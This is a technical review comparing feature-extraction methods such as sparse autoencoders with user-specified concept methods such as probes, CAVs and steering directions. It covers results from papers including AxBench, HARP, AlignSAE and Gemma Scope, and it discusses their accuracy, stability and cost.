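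t₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and t₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2.

These are also independent and follow standard bell curves, and they determine s₁ and s₂, so no amount of data can show which pair is the real one.

In 2019, Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved a much more general version. They assumed two or more independent factors with a continuous probability density, no labels, and no restrictions on how the factors produce the data. Under these assumptions, infinitely many alternative sets of factors mix all the original ones and produce exactly the same distribution of data. Finding the original factors therefore requires some further assumption or some labels, though the theorem doesn't show that this is impossible in practice.

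Sparse autoencoders are built on the added assumption that only a few features are present at once. Suppose that s₁ and s₂ are each zero 90% of the time. Describing an input with s₁ and s₂ then takes 0.2 non-zero values on average. Describing it with t₁ and t₂ takes about 0.38, because an input with just one of the original factors needs two non-zero values, so choosing the sparser description recovers the original factors.

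Peng and colleagues prove that a sparse description can be unique under these conditions:

- Every activation is exactly a sum of at most K features, each with a non-negative strength.
- The directions differ enough that different sparse combinations produce clearly different activations.
- Every combination of K features occurs, with enough variety in their strengths.

No other dictionary of the same size can then describe all the activations using K or fewer entries for each input. A smaller dictionary needs at least 2K entries for some inputs.

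The last condition is hard to meet because real text won't contain every combination of topics, and some features imply others, as "husky" implies "dog". Peng and colleagues extend part of their theory to such hierarchies, but there only the inputs on which each feature is active are uniquely determined, and the feature's direction can vary.

### Evidence that some features last

According to the same theory, a dictionary too small to hold every feature will still recover the most common ones, and larger dictionaries will keep these and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this by training dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on two large models that turn texts into lists of numbers so the texts can be searched and compared.

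About 70% of the directions in the dictionary with 4,096 entries had a match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for directions from principal component analysis (PCA).

This is good evidence that the features are not accidents of training, but it is compatible with the instability that Choi and colleagues found. About 70% of 4,096 entries is fewer than 3,000, or around 2% of the largest dictionary. The common features could be stable while many of the rare ones change from run to run. A user looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour would probably depend on the rare ones.

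The mathematical guarantee is also weak. If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of features the theorem guarantees a dictionary will recover grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size. In simulations, dictionaries recovered far more.

### Making the dictionaries more consistent

Choi and colleagues suspect that part of the instability comes from the encoder, which computes all the feature values in a single step and often gets them slightly wrong. Training then adjusts the directions to fit the wrong values. Their method, ConSDL, removes the encoder and searches for the best sparse values for each input. It then recalculates the chosen values without the sparsity penalty, which would make them too small. It also discourages features that are active together from having nearly the same direction.

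The first test of ConSDL used artificial activations built from known directions. With 3,072 directions, all equally common, a top-k autoencoder found directions with an average similarity of 0.98 to the true ones. With 12,288 directions, the average similarity fell to 0.18. ConSDL recovered the directions almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings, which varied in the number of directions and how common each one was.

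The improvement was smaller on four real networks. The directions from separate ConSDL runs had an average similarity of 0.84, which is 17.6% higher than the average for six kinds of autoencoder but only 1.9% higher than the best of them. For the feature values, ConSDL's advantage over the best autoencoder was 13.3%. All four networks were small by current standards.

Consistency alone can be a misleading target. When Choi and colleagues left out the step that discourages similar entries, similarity across runs on CLIP rose from 0.78 to 0.85, but 5,564 of the 12,288 entries were duplicates.

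Consistent features don't necessarily match human words better. A standard autoencoder had one feature for beer bottles, while ConSDL had several, including ones for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. One test measured how well the single best feature picked out categories that people had labelled. ConSDL did best on CLIP but not on DINOv2, another image network, and it roughly matched the best autoencoders on two language models.

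### When "dog" leaves out huskies

The sparsity penalty can also distort a feature in a way that isn't apparent from its name. Suppose a layer represents "dog" by (1, 0) and the traits specific to huskies by (0, 1). A husky has both, so its activations are (1, 1). A dictionary with an entry for each direction needs both entries to rebuild these activations, each with the value 1. A single entry along (0.71, 0.71) can rebuild them with a value of 1.41, which lowers the sparsity penalty from 2λ to 1.41λ.

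Training therefore favours a "husky" feature that includes the general dog direction, and a "dog" feature that switches off for huskies. David Chanin and colleagues studied this effect in 2024 and called it absorption. The pictures that activate the "dog" feature most strongly will all show dogs, so "dog" will seem an excellent name. To discover that huskies are missing, someone has to start from labelled pictures of dogs and check which ones the feature misses.

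Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, looked for hierarchies of general and specific features in autoencoders trained on images. They linked two features if the general one was usually active whenever the specific one was. In a top-k autoencoder trained on CLIP, about a third of the features fitted into such a hierarchy, nearly all of it only two levels deep. A Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns to rebuild activations at several levels of sparsity, produced a deeper hierarchy. Some of its groups made sense, such as a chicken feature above features for roosters, hens and eggs. Others reflected CLIP's training on captions, such as one in which a "pool" feature covered both swimming pools and billiard tables.

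They also found a milder form of absorption, in which the general and the specific feature were both active but a strong value for the specific one tended to reduce the value of the general one. The study probably understates absorption overall, because it would never link a "husky" feature to "dog" if "husky" completely switched "dog" off.

Building a hierarchy into the autoencoder made the general and specific features active together, but the features meant to be specific were often no more specific than the general ones. Relaxing the sparsity limit, so that more features can be active on each text, may work better. Peng and colleagues found that a feature for texts beginning with "a" became less accurate as dictionaries grew, then recovered in the largest ones. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active features per text as the largest.

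### When the concept is a curve

Some concepts, such as age, temperature and time of day, vary continuously. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) show in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that the activations for several such concepts lie along smooth curves and surfaces in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved the activations gradually from the typical position for Wednesday to the one for Thursday, the model's predictions also changed gradually, so the shape affects the output.

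Suppose a layer arranges the times of day around a circle. A dictionary with directions for midnight, 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. can describe every point on the circle by mixing at most two of them. A dictionary with directions for 4 a.m., noon and 8 p.m. can do this equally well. But the closest directions in the two dictionaries have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so a comparison of training runs would count all the directions as different.

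Bhalla and colleagues propose this as one explanation for unstable dictionaries. It also shows how names can mislead. A description of the first dictionary might list "midnight" and "8 a.m." features as separate concepts without revealing that the network represents time as a circle. In practice, the features are often less clear-cut, because autoencoders tend to spread a curve over many overlapping ones.

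One proposal is to search for groups of features that are active together, or that systematically are not active at the same time, and to interpret each group as a whole. In artificial data with known shapes, this recovered the shapes without labels. If real networks represent many concepts through such groups, a single feature is often too small a unit to name.

### Can a random explanation look faithful?

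Most of these problems concern what a feature means. A separate question is whether the features and their stated importance for each class account for the network's answers. Many methods include their own measure of this. Kumar and Ahuja tested these measures in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (CVPR 2026).

One check for measures of explanation quality starts from an explanation that must be right because it consists of the weights of the network's own final layer. The check then replaces the importances with random numbers, and after that the directions as well. A good measure should give the original explanation a perfect score and the random versions worse ones.

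They compared a measure from ICE, which rebuilds the activations from the features, with the completeness measure of Yeh and colleagues, which trains a small extra network to rebuild them. Their own measure, SURF, multiplies each feature's value by its importance for a class and adds the results. The table gives the average error in the class probabilities, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for the largest possible error.

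| Measure | True directions and importances | Random importances | Random directions and importances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| ICE | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

The completeness measure rated the random explanation as much better than the true one. This measure trains an extra network, so its result may depend more on how well that training went than on the explanation. The measure from ICE correctly rejected random directions and failed only on random importances, which it doesn't use. That is a smaller fault, but users reading a list of the "most important" features need the importances to be right.

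Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven extraction methods on a network that recognises 101 kinds of object. A sparse autoencoder had the lowest error, 0.195. ICE's error was 0.628 and CRAFT's was 0.878, hardly better than random. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that many explanations that look convincing are not faithful.

The result for CRAFT deserves some caution, because much of the error may come from importances on the wrong scale. CRAFT's explanation still put the same class first as the network in 90.6% of cases, and its importances are shares of the output's variance, which were not designed to serve as weights in a sum. ICE and CRAFT also build a separate dictionary for each class, while SURF tests how well each dictionary predicts that class's score on pictures of every class. SURF applies only to the final layer, where the step from features to class scores is linear.

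### Reserving entries for the user's concepts

If naming features afterwards is unreliable, one alternative is to choose some names beforehand. *AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) adds a reserved entry for each of the user's concepts to a sparse autoencoder and leaves the other entries free. The autoencoder first learns to rebuild activations without labels. A second training stage uses labels to make the right reserved entry active for each concept. This stage also penalises correlations between reserved and free entries, and trains a small extra network to answer questions from the reserved entries alone.

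The researchers tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, after training it on invented biographies of 1,000 people. The concepts were six kinds of fact, such as birth city, university and employer. In one middle layer, the entry reserved for the correct concept was the most active one for every ordinary test question and for 91% of questions with unfamiliar wording. In the earliest layer, it was the most active for only 24% of ordinary questions, so the method can't create a clean concept from activations that don't yet contain it.

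Yang and colleagues also measured how many entries each concept is spread over. If B_k is the share of a concept's total activity that falls on entry k, the effective number of entries is

exp(−Σ B_k log B_k).

A concept spread evenly over four entries scores 4. If one entry has 70% of the activity and three others have 10% each, the score is about 2.6. Ordinary autoencoders spread each concept over hundreds or thousands of entries. With AlignSAE, the score was close to 1 in the deeper layers.

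This comparison may overstate AlignSAE's advantage. The formula as defined covers only the six reserved entries, so AlignSAE's result could never exceed 6, and it would not count any trace of "university" in the 10,000 free entries. An ordinary autoencoder's figures are in the hundreds, so they must cover far more entries.

Testing whether an entry controls the model's output is more convincing. When researchers asked for a person's birth date but strengthened the "university" entry, the model named the person's university instead. Such swaps produced exactly the right answer in 85% of cases at the best strength. However, an entry can detect a concept fairly well and still give almost no control over it. Without the penalty on correlations, the right reserved entry was still the most active for 69% of questions with unfamiliar wording, but swaps worked only 5% of the time.

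AlignSAE loses some of the appeal of feature extraction because its reserved entries can only contain concepts that the user thought of. Any unexpected cue ends up among the free entries, which still need names. Yang and colleagues point out that their training creates the one-to-one match between concepts and entries, which may not reflect how the model itself organises the information. For example, GPT-2 might store "university" across many directions, even though the reserved entry gives it a single value.

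## Which approach does better on which task?

Someone who wants to know whether a text mentions basketball can train a probe on labelled texts, or search a dictionary of features for one that is active on texts that mention basketball. Both methods use the same activations, so we can compare them. Most direct comparisons use language models and sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and the results depend heavily on whether the user already knows what to look for.

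### Detecting a concept that the user can name

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 sets of labelled texts, each with a yes-or-no question. The questions range from ones that are easy for a person, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, to hard ones, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. They ran the texts through the language model Gemma-2-9B and recorded one layer's activations at the last token of each text.

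They trained ordinary probes on these activations in five ways, including logistic regression and small neural networks. They also trained probes on the features of published sparse autoencoders. For each dictionary entry i, they measured how much its average value differs between texts with the concept and texts without it:

difference for entry i = |mean of u_i with − mean of u_i without|.

They kept the 16 or 128 entries with the largest differences and fitted logistic regression to those alone. Both kinds of probe use the same labels, so the test shows whether dictionary features are better inputs to a probe than neurons are. There was some reason to expect that they would be, because if the dictionary has an entry for basketball, a probe only has to find that entry, which should take few examples.

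To avoid picking a winner after seeing the final results, Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who tries several methods, keeps the one that best ranks a set of validation examples, as measured by AUC, and uses it on new texts. They ran the simulation with and without SAE probes among the options.

With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, yet the average AUC on new texts fell slightly. This can happen because validation scores are partly luck. Suppose that on every dataset the best ordinary probe has a true AUC of 0.900 and the best SAE probe has 0.884, and that each validation score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The SAE probe then gets the higher validation score on about 13% of datasets, close to 14 in 113. Choosing it lowers the AUC on new texts by 0.016 each time, so the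 average across all datasets falls by about 0.002. In the real test, SAE probes may have been better on a few datasets, but any such gains didn't make up for the unlucky choices.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether dictionary features are more useful when training data are scarce, imbalanced or mislabeled, and found no meaningful advantage. They tried training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples, and sets in which 5% to 95% of the examples had the concept. The practitioner chose SAE probes on up to 40 datasets, but average performance did not improve meaningfully at any setting. They also flipped up to half of the training labels. Because wrong labels make validation scores unreliable, they compared logistic regression directly with one SAE probe in this test, and the SAE probe did no better.

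SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. In one of eight such tests, the probes were trained to detect the phrase "living room" in English and tested on French translations. The best single feature had an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French, because it wasn't active on the French phrase. Readers couldn't predict this from a description of the feature such as "mentions of living rooms".

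These results seem to conflict with a 2024 report by Trenton Bricken and colleagues, who found a slight advantage for SAE probes. They used one dataset and took each feature's highest value anywhere in the text instead of its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues also used the highest values, the share of datasets on which SAE probes beat ordinary probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes could still use only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues added an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to use, the share fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the SAE probes' wins had depended on using more of the text.

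One result favoured the dictionary. In a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, a single feature was active on many sentences labelled grammatical that looked ungrammatical. Three language models classified 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority verdict differed from the labels in 25% of cases. On disputed sentences, the feature matched the majority far more often than logistic regression did. This makes sense because a probe learns some of the mistakes in its training labels, whereas the feature was learned without labels. But the language models are an imperfect standard, since native speakers in an earlier check disagreed with only 13% of the labels. Logistic regression had also revealed mislabelled sentences, so the dictionary wasn't needed to discover the problem.

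Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect list of a model's features might improve probes only a little. Their results are therefore weak evidence about whether dictionary features are real parts of the model, but they strongly support starting with an ordinary probe when a user has labelled examples of a concept.

### A benchmark built from feature descriptions

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering on the same 500 concepts, using two sizes of Gemma 2 and two layers of each. The concepts came from descriptions a language model had written for the features of published autoencoders, so each concept had a feature that supposedly matched it. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 training texts that express it, and the researchers added 72 that don't. The test texts included harder cases, such as texts that use a related word in a different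 sense.

The table shows average results. Detection is measured by AUC, and steering on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
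| LoRA | not applicable | 0.615 |

(ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single direction to detect a concept and steer towards it. LoRA is a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.)

For detection, the features did badly when Wu and colleagues chose them by their descriptions. When they used the training texts to choose the best feature for each concept, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, which closes about nine tenths of the gap to the best method. The dictionaries often contained a good detector for a concept, but the matching description belonged to a different feature. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to the tendency of such descriptions to focus on particular words and miss broader subjects.

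The benchmark may also be too easy to separate the better methods from each other. Counting words, with no access to the model's activations, scored 0.914. A language model that has to include a concept in a text tends to use telltale words. But an easy task doesn't explain the low score of the features chosen by description, which did much worse than counting words.

In the detection task, prompting means asking a separate language model whether the text contains the concept. The answer gives no information about Gemma's activations, so prompting isn't comparable with the other detection methods and can't replace a probe for a user who wants to know what Gemma represents.

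### Steering towards a known concept

To steer with a direction v, Wu and colleagues add a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes, so that z becomes z + αv. A language model then rates the response from 0 to 2 on three questions: whether it includes the concept, whether it follows the user's instruction, and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings,

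score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

and it is 0 if any rating is 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. The formula penalises a model that writes about baseball but ignores the question. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on ten instructions, using half of the instructions to choose the strength and the other half to measure the score.

Good detection didn't guarantee good steering. The linear probe was almost the best detector but steered worse than the SAE features, while the difference of means steered better than both. In the earlier brightness example, too, the direction that best separated the pictures was not the direction in which the concept changed the activations. Choosing SAE features with the training texts greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. Whether a user-specified concept beats an extracted feature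 at steering depends on how the user turns the examples into a direction.

Prompting beat every method that changes activations, and its lead was larger on the bigger model. Prompting is the right standard for someone who only wants an answer that mentions baseball, since they can simply ask for one, but it can't show whether a "baseball" feature makes the model write about baseball. Jørgensen and Hansen also point out that developers train these models to follow instructions, which may make prompting an unfair baseline.

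Jørgensen and Hansen repeated the steering test with features they had matched to tags on forum posts. They fixed a feature at a high value on every token while Gemma-2-9B answered 20 instructions. With the "alcohol" feature, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then added a warning about excessive drinking, a response that scored 1.5.

For several forums, the average score was close to AxBench's figure for LoRA, but still below prompting. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random features and used the published descriptions, they got scores about as low as Wu and colleagues had. The improvement therefore came from how they chose and named the features, not from a generally more favourable set-up.

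It is less clear that the features match LoRA. The LoRA score comes from the original AxBench concepts, which include awkward ones such as "references to JSON objects and their properties in programming contexts". The forum tags are simpler, and prompting scored higher with them, so LoRA might have too. Prompting was tested on the same tags as the features, so it is a fairer comparison. The features came close to prompting on the rating for including the concept, but prompting still scored higher overall.

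Jørgensen and Hansen also chose the steering strength separately for each feature, and say that AxBench used one strength for all features. But Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for each concept in AxBench, so this probably doesn't explain the difference. The matching helped beyond providing simpler names, since the selected features steered better than random ones even under their old descriptions. However, Jørgensen and Hansen couldn't steer Llama-3.1-8B well with features from another published set of autoencoders.

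This success also depends on having labels, which here are the users' tags. Someone with the same tagged posts could instead compute a difference of means or train ReFT-r1, but the study doesn't report how well either method would steer towards these tags. The results show that some features have the effects their names suggest, but they don't show that an autoencoder is the best way to control a model once labels are available.

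### Finding what nobody specified

After these negative results, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it would give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In their position paper, Peng and colleagues argue that the results apply only to tasks such as detection and steering, where the user already knows the concept. They argue that autoencoders are especially useful for finding unknown concepts, such as what makes newspaper readers click on a headline, because an autoencoder's dictionary provides a list of candidates, while someone has to name a concept before training a probe.

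They attribute the poor detection results to lost information. An autoencoder computes its features from the activations, so the features can't contain anything about the text that the activations don't. With unlimited labels, a probe on the activations should therefore do at least as well as a probe on the features. With only a few labeled examples, the features could still help if they summarize the activations well, so the experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues with scarce data are better evidence than this argument alone.

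Mistakes in a feature also matter less for discovery than for detection. A "protest" feature that misses half of the headlines about protests is a poor detector, but it may still suggest that such headlines attract readers. A person can then test that idea by labeling the headlines without using the feature.

The main evidence that extracted features can suggest useful hypotheses comes from a 2025 study by Rajiv Movva and colleagues. They used texts paired with a numerical outcome, such as headlines and how many readers engaged with each. They represented each text as a list of numbers, trained a sparse autoencoder on these lists, and selected the features that best predicted the outcome. A language model then turned each selected feature into a hypothesis, such as that headlines about a certain subject get more engagement. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than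 topic models, counts of word sequences or asking a language model for ideas, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

Movva and his colleagues are the same five people who wrote the position paper, so confirmation by others would be valuable. Their method also explains the texts and their readers, not the network, which is used only to read the texts. When researchers apply the same steps to the output of language models, the results describe those models. One study found that a larger model handled archaic spellings, such as "wood" for "would", better than a smaller model from the same family.

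Jack Lindsey and colleagues provided more direct evidence in 2025 by tracing how a language model arrives at its answers. They asked a model for a rhyming couplet, and it ended the first line in "grab it" and the second in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active at the end of the first line, which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme before starting the second. They confirmed this by changing the activations. When the model added 36 and 59, one feature was active for adding a number near 40 to one near 50 and another for a final digit of 5, and together they led to the answer 95.

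A user could have used a probe to test whether the model represents "rabbit" at the end of the first line, but only after suspecting that it plans its rhymes. Hardly anyone would have proposed a concept like "roughly 40 plus roughly 50". These examples were selected, though, so they don't show how often extracting features finds the true explanation, or whether a different method would have found the same one.

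Ordinary probes can sometimes reveal unsuspected cues too. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for features that distinguish text written by ChatGPT from text written by people. One had an AUC of 0.82 but was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts in the collection more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. The researchers then ran an ordinary probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it too responded most to punctuation. A user who had looked at what activates the probe could have discovered the flaw without a dictionary. However, a dictionary can separate several cues, while a probe combines them in one direction.

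### Discovery without a dictionary

In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) ask whether a trained dictionary reveals anything that searching stored activations wouldn't. They saved 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, each with the text around its token. Their method, HARP, gives a language model this collection and a few simple operations, but not the text that the activation it has to explain came from.

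The language model retrieves the stored activations most similar to the one in question and reads the accompanying texts. If several are about music, it averages their activations to get a "music" direction. It then removes this direction from the original activation and searches again to see what else is there. For an activation a and a direction u of length 1, the remainder is

a′ = a − (a·u)u.

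In the report's first example, the activations are a = (3, 1) and the "striped" direction is u = (0.6, 0.8), so a·u is 2.6. Subtracting 2.6u from a leaves (1.44, −1.08), which has no component along u. If the next search still finds music, removing one direction wasn't enough, and the language model can remove several at once.

Balasubramanian and Feizi compared HARP with a published sparse autoencoder and an activation oracle, a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. For each of 200 summaries of US bills and 200 Wikipedia passages, they averaged the activations over the text and had each method name five main concepts. With a language model as judge, HARP covered 1.6 to 1.9 times as much of the content as the other two did.

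They also ran tests with known answers. Some used ten of the AxBench concepts, and others used models fine-tuned to hide something, such as a secret word that the model gives clues to but never outputs.

| Task | HARP | Sparse autoencoder | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a concept (AUC) | 0.892 | 0.704 | 0.877 |
| Detecting it among closely related texts (AUC) | 0.856 | 0.693 | 0.756 |
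| Guessing the secret word | 73% | 51% | 80% |
| Guessing the gender a model assumes its user has | 94% | 72% | 91% |

The secret-word test is the strongest evidence against the claim that finding unknown concepts requires a dictionary. HARP searched only once per activation and guessed the common theme of the results, yet it did much better than the autoencoder. The detection result is less surprising. When the concept is known, the language model writes matched examples with and without it, and the difference of their means gives an ordinary concept direction. Difference of means had already beaten autoencoder features in AxBench. HARP also steered better, scoring 0.20 against 0.02, but on only ten concepts.

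The comparison of discovery methods put the autoencoder at a disadvantage. Balasubramanian and Feizi used an autoencoder trained on general text, whereas Movva and colleagues trained theirs on the kind of text they wanted to study. HARP did poorly on the bills at first because its collection contained few legal documents, so the researchers added some. Being able to add documents is an advantage of HARP, but the researchers made no equivalent change to the autoencoder. For the autoencoder, they also relied on published feature descriptions, which AxBench had already shown to be unreliable.

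HARP also had a different task, describing one passage at a time, whereas hypothesis generation looks for patterns across a whole collection. A dictionary gives every text a value for the same features, which makes it easy to relate them to an outcome such as engagement. HARP creates new directions for each activation, and the comparison has not yet shown that these can be used in the same way. The results weaken the case for autoencoders as general tools of discovery, but do not undermine the findings about hypothesis generation.

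### Discovered and annotated concepts in skin images

For images of skin lesions, *Beyond Heatmaps* (Hossain, Amirli and colleagues, 2026) compares concepts found without labels with concepts that people annotated. The researchers built a network that distinguishes melanoma from harmless moles in close-up photographs. They cut the training pictures into patches, ran them through a trained image network and used non-negative factorisation, as CRAFT does, to find about ten recurring features. A second network combines these features into a diagnosis. People later looked at the matching patches and gave the features names such as "pigment-pattern-like".

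The table gives the AUC for diagnosis on two public collections. CAW, MICA and CBE, like the post-hoc bottlenecks, use annotated or expert-chosen concepts.

| Model | Source of the concepts | Derm7pt (827 pictures) | PH2 (200 pictures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Discovered | 0.868 | 0.960 |
| The same with a linear classifier | Discovered | 0.810 | 0.887 |
| CAW | Specified | 0.886 | not reported |
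| MICA without a bottleneck | Specified | 0.856 | 0.982 |
| MICA with a bottleneck | Specified | 0.841 | 0.977 |
| CBE | Specified | 0.766 | 0.976 |
| Post-hoc bottleneck with a side channel | Specified | 0.833 | 0.923 |
| Post-hoc bottleneck | Specified | 0.730 | 0.783 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | None | 0.828 | 0.903 |

The discovered concepts came second on the larger collection and fourth on the smaller one, so doing without annotation didn't reduce accuracy much. But Hossain and colleagues copied the other concept models' scores from the original publications, and those models may have been trained and tested on different pictures. The test sets are also small. Hossain and colleagues held back 15% of PH2 for testing, which is 30 pictures. If six of them showed melanomas, there would be 144 pairs of a melanoma and a mole, and the 0.022 gap to the best model would come from about three pairs.

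The source of the concepts also seems to matter less than the rest of the network. When a simple linear classifier replaced the second network, the discovered concepts did worse than an ordinary ResNet-50. On Derm7pt, MobileNet-V2, another ordinary network, scored 0.901, higher than every concept model in the table.

For each concept, the second network receives a long list of numbers, the weighted average of the matching patches' activations, rather than a single score. As in concept embedding models, this list can carry information that the concept's name doesn't convey, so part of the accuracy may come from details that a doctor wouldn't learn from the label "pigment-pattern-like".

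These figures compare diagnoses, not the quality of the explanations. An annotated concept such as an irregular pigment network has a clinical meaning from the start, though the model's score for it can be wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that removing the features ranked as most important changed the predictions more than removing random ones, which supports the ranking. They didn't test whether dermatologists would recognise the features or agree with their names.

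## What does each approach cost?

Most of the work in using a user-specified concept is preparing labelled examples, which the user must repeat for every new concept. Feature extraction takes the most work at the start, when someone has to train a dictionary and name its entries. Both approaches take people's time and can reduce accuracy.

### Labels

A CAV needs few labels. Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures for some concepts. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) recommends at least 60, because accuracy stayed high beyond that number in the three image networks tested.

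A concept bottleneck model needs a label for every concept on every training example. The experiments by Koh and colleagues needed 1.32 million labels for the birds and about 364,000 for the knee X-rays. At ten seconds per label, a doctor would take about 1,000 hours to label the X-rays. Koh and colleagues could use existing labels, but a hospital with its own list of concepts would have to pay for new ones.

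Labelling whole classes takes much less work. With 200 species and 112 attributes, someone with a field guide would have to fill in only 22,400 values. But the later audit of the bird models showed that such labels let a network infer the colour of a bird's belly from its head.

Existing documents can also supply labels. For chest X-rays, Schmalwasser and colleagues used a program to record which concepts each radiologist's report mentioned. This takes almost no extra work, but a radiologist may not mention everything that is visible. The resulting CAVs separated X-rays that showed a concept from those that didn't with about 72% accuracy, compared with 82–95% for everyday concepts in other networks. The labels may partly explain the lower accuracy, or the medical concepts may be harder to detect.

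Language models reduce the work of labelling further. In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini wrote all 36,000 training texts that express a concept. People only need to check a sample. If a person labels 100 texts and agrees with the language model on 90 of them, the estimated agreement is 90% with a standard error of 3 percentage points, whether the model labelled a thousand texts or a million. Without this check, the user doesn't know whether the labels match the concept they meant.

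### Computing a concept direction

Training one linear classifier is cheap, but TCAV typically trains 500 for each concept and layer, and the layers of image networks can be very large. Schmalwasser and colleagues propose a shortcut called FastCAV. It averages the activations of the concept pictures, subtracts the average over all the pictures, and scales the result to length 1:

v ∝ mean of h(x) over the concept pictures − mean of h(x) over all pictures.

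In the earlier two-neuron example, subtracting the overall average of (1.5, 2) from the striped average of (2.5, 2) gives (1, 0), the same direction as the difference of means. The overall average always lies on the line between the averages of the two sets, so FastCAV is the same method as the difference of means. The study's main contribution is to measure how much time FastCAV saves.

The table gives the average time to compute one CAV from 60 concept pictures and 60 random ones.

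| Network | Activations per layer, on average | FastCAV | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 140,560 | 1.1 seconds | 50.5 seconds |
| Inception-v3 | 206,169 | 0.4 seconds | 44.7 seconds |
| ResNet-50 | 341,197 | 1.1 seconds | 135.4 seconds |
| EVA-02-L/14 | 899,653 | 6.1 seconds | 301.6 seconds |
| RegNetY | 1,869,479 | 8.2 seconds | stopped after four days in total |

Schmalwasser and colleagues report an average speed-up of 46.4-fold and a maximum of 63.6-fold. The times for ResNet-50 imply a speed-up of about 120-fold, so the reported average and maximum probably come from a different selection of layers.

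At these speeds, computing 500 CAVs for one concept in one layer of ResNet-50 takes almost 19 hours with the support vector machine and about nine minutes with FastCAV. The time saved hardly matters in a smaller network. For the chest X-rays, a support vector machine took 0.44 seconds per CAV, so 500 would take less than four minutes.

FastCAV classified pictures about as accurately as the support vector machine, and the two methods' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 to 0.90. FastCAV's directions also varied less from run to run. In ResNet-50, directions computed with different random pictures had an average similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.40 for the support vector machine. But the concept pictures stayed the same, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect of errors in those pictures. Schmalwasser and colleagues leave entanglement between concepts to later work.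 FastCAV is faster, but it will still produce the wrong "grass" direction if every picture of grass also shows a cow.

The time saved makes larger studies possible. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch and, after every pass through the training images, computed CAVs for a collection of textures in four layers, using 100 random sets each time. That is 400 CAVs per texture per pass, which would take about 15 hours with the slower method. "Wave" was the best-learned texture in the first block of layers but only the 32nd best in the last, while "lined" stayed near the top throughout.

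### Training a dictionary

A probe needs activations from a hundred or so examples, while a dictionary for a language model needs them from billions of tokens. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind trained autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, each on 4 to 16 billion tokens. In the model with 9 billion parameters, a layer's activations for one token are 3,584 four-byte numbers, so the activations for 8 billion tokens take up about 115 terabytes for a single place in a single layer.

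The main release has more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million features in total. To train them, the researchers stored about 20 pebibytes (22 million gigabytes) of activations and used more than 20% as much computing as it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They calculate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as running the language model again to regenerate them.

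Training a single dictionary takes much less computation. When training one with about 131,000 entries on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, Lieberum and colleagues could process a batch of 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds. At that rate, 8 billion tokens take about 24 hours, not counting the time to produce the activations. Each dictionary usually covers one layer, so explaining a whole model means repeating the work for every layer. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, calls the computation required a major barrier to wider use.

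According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the autoencoders and transcoders in the next release, for the Gemma 3 models, required about 110 petabytes of storage, almost five times as much as the first release, and have over a trillion parameters in total. In the technical paper on the release, also titled *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) say that such suites still take more resources than probing.

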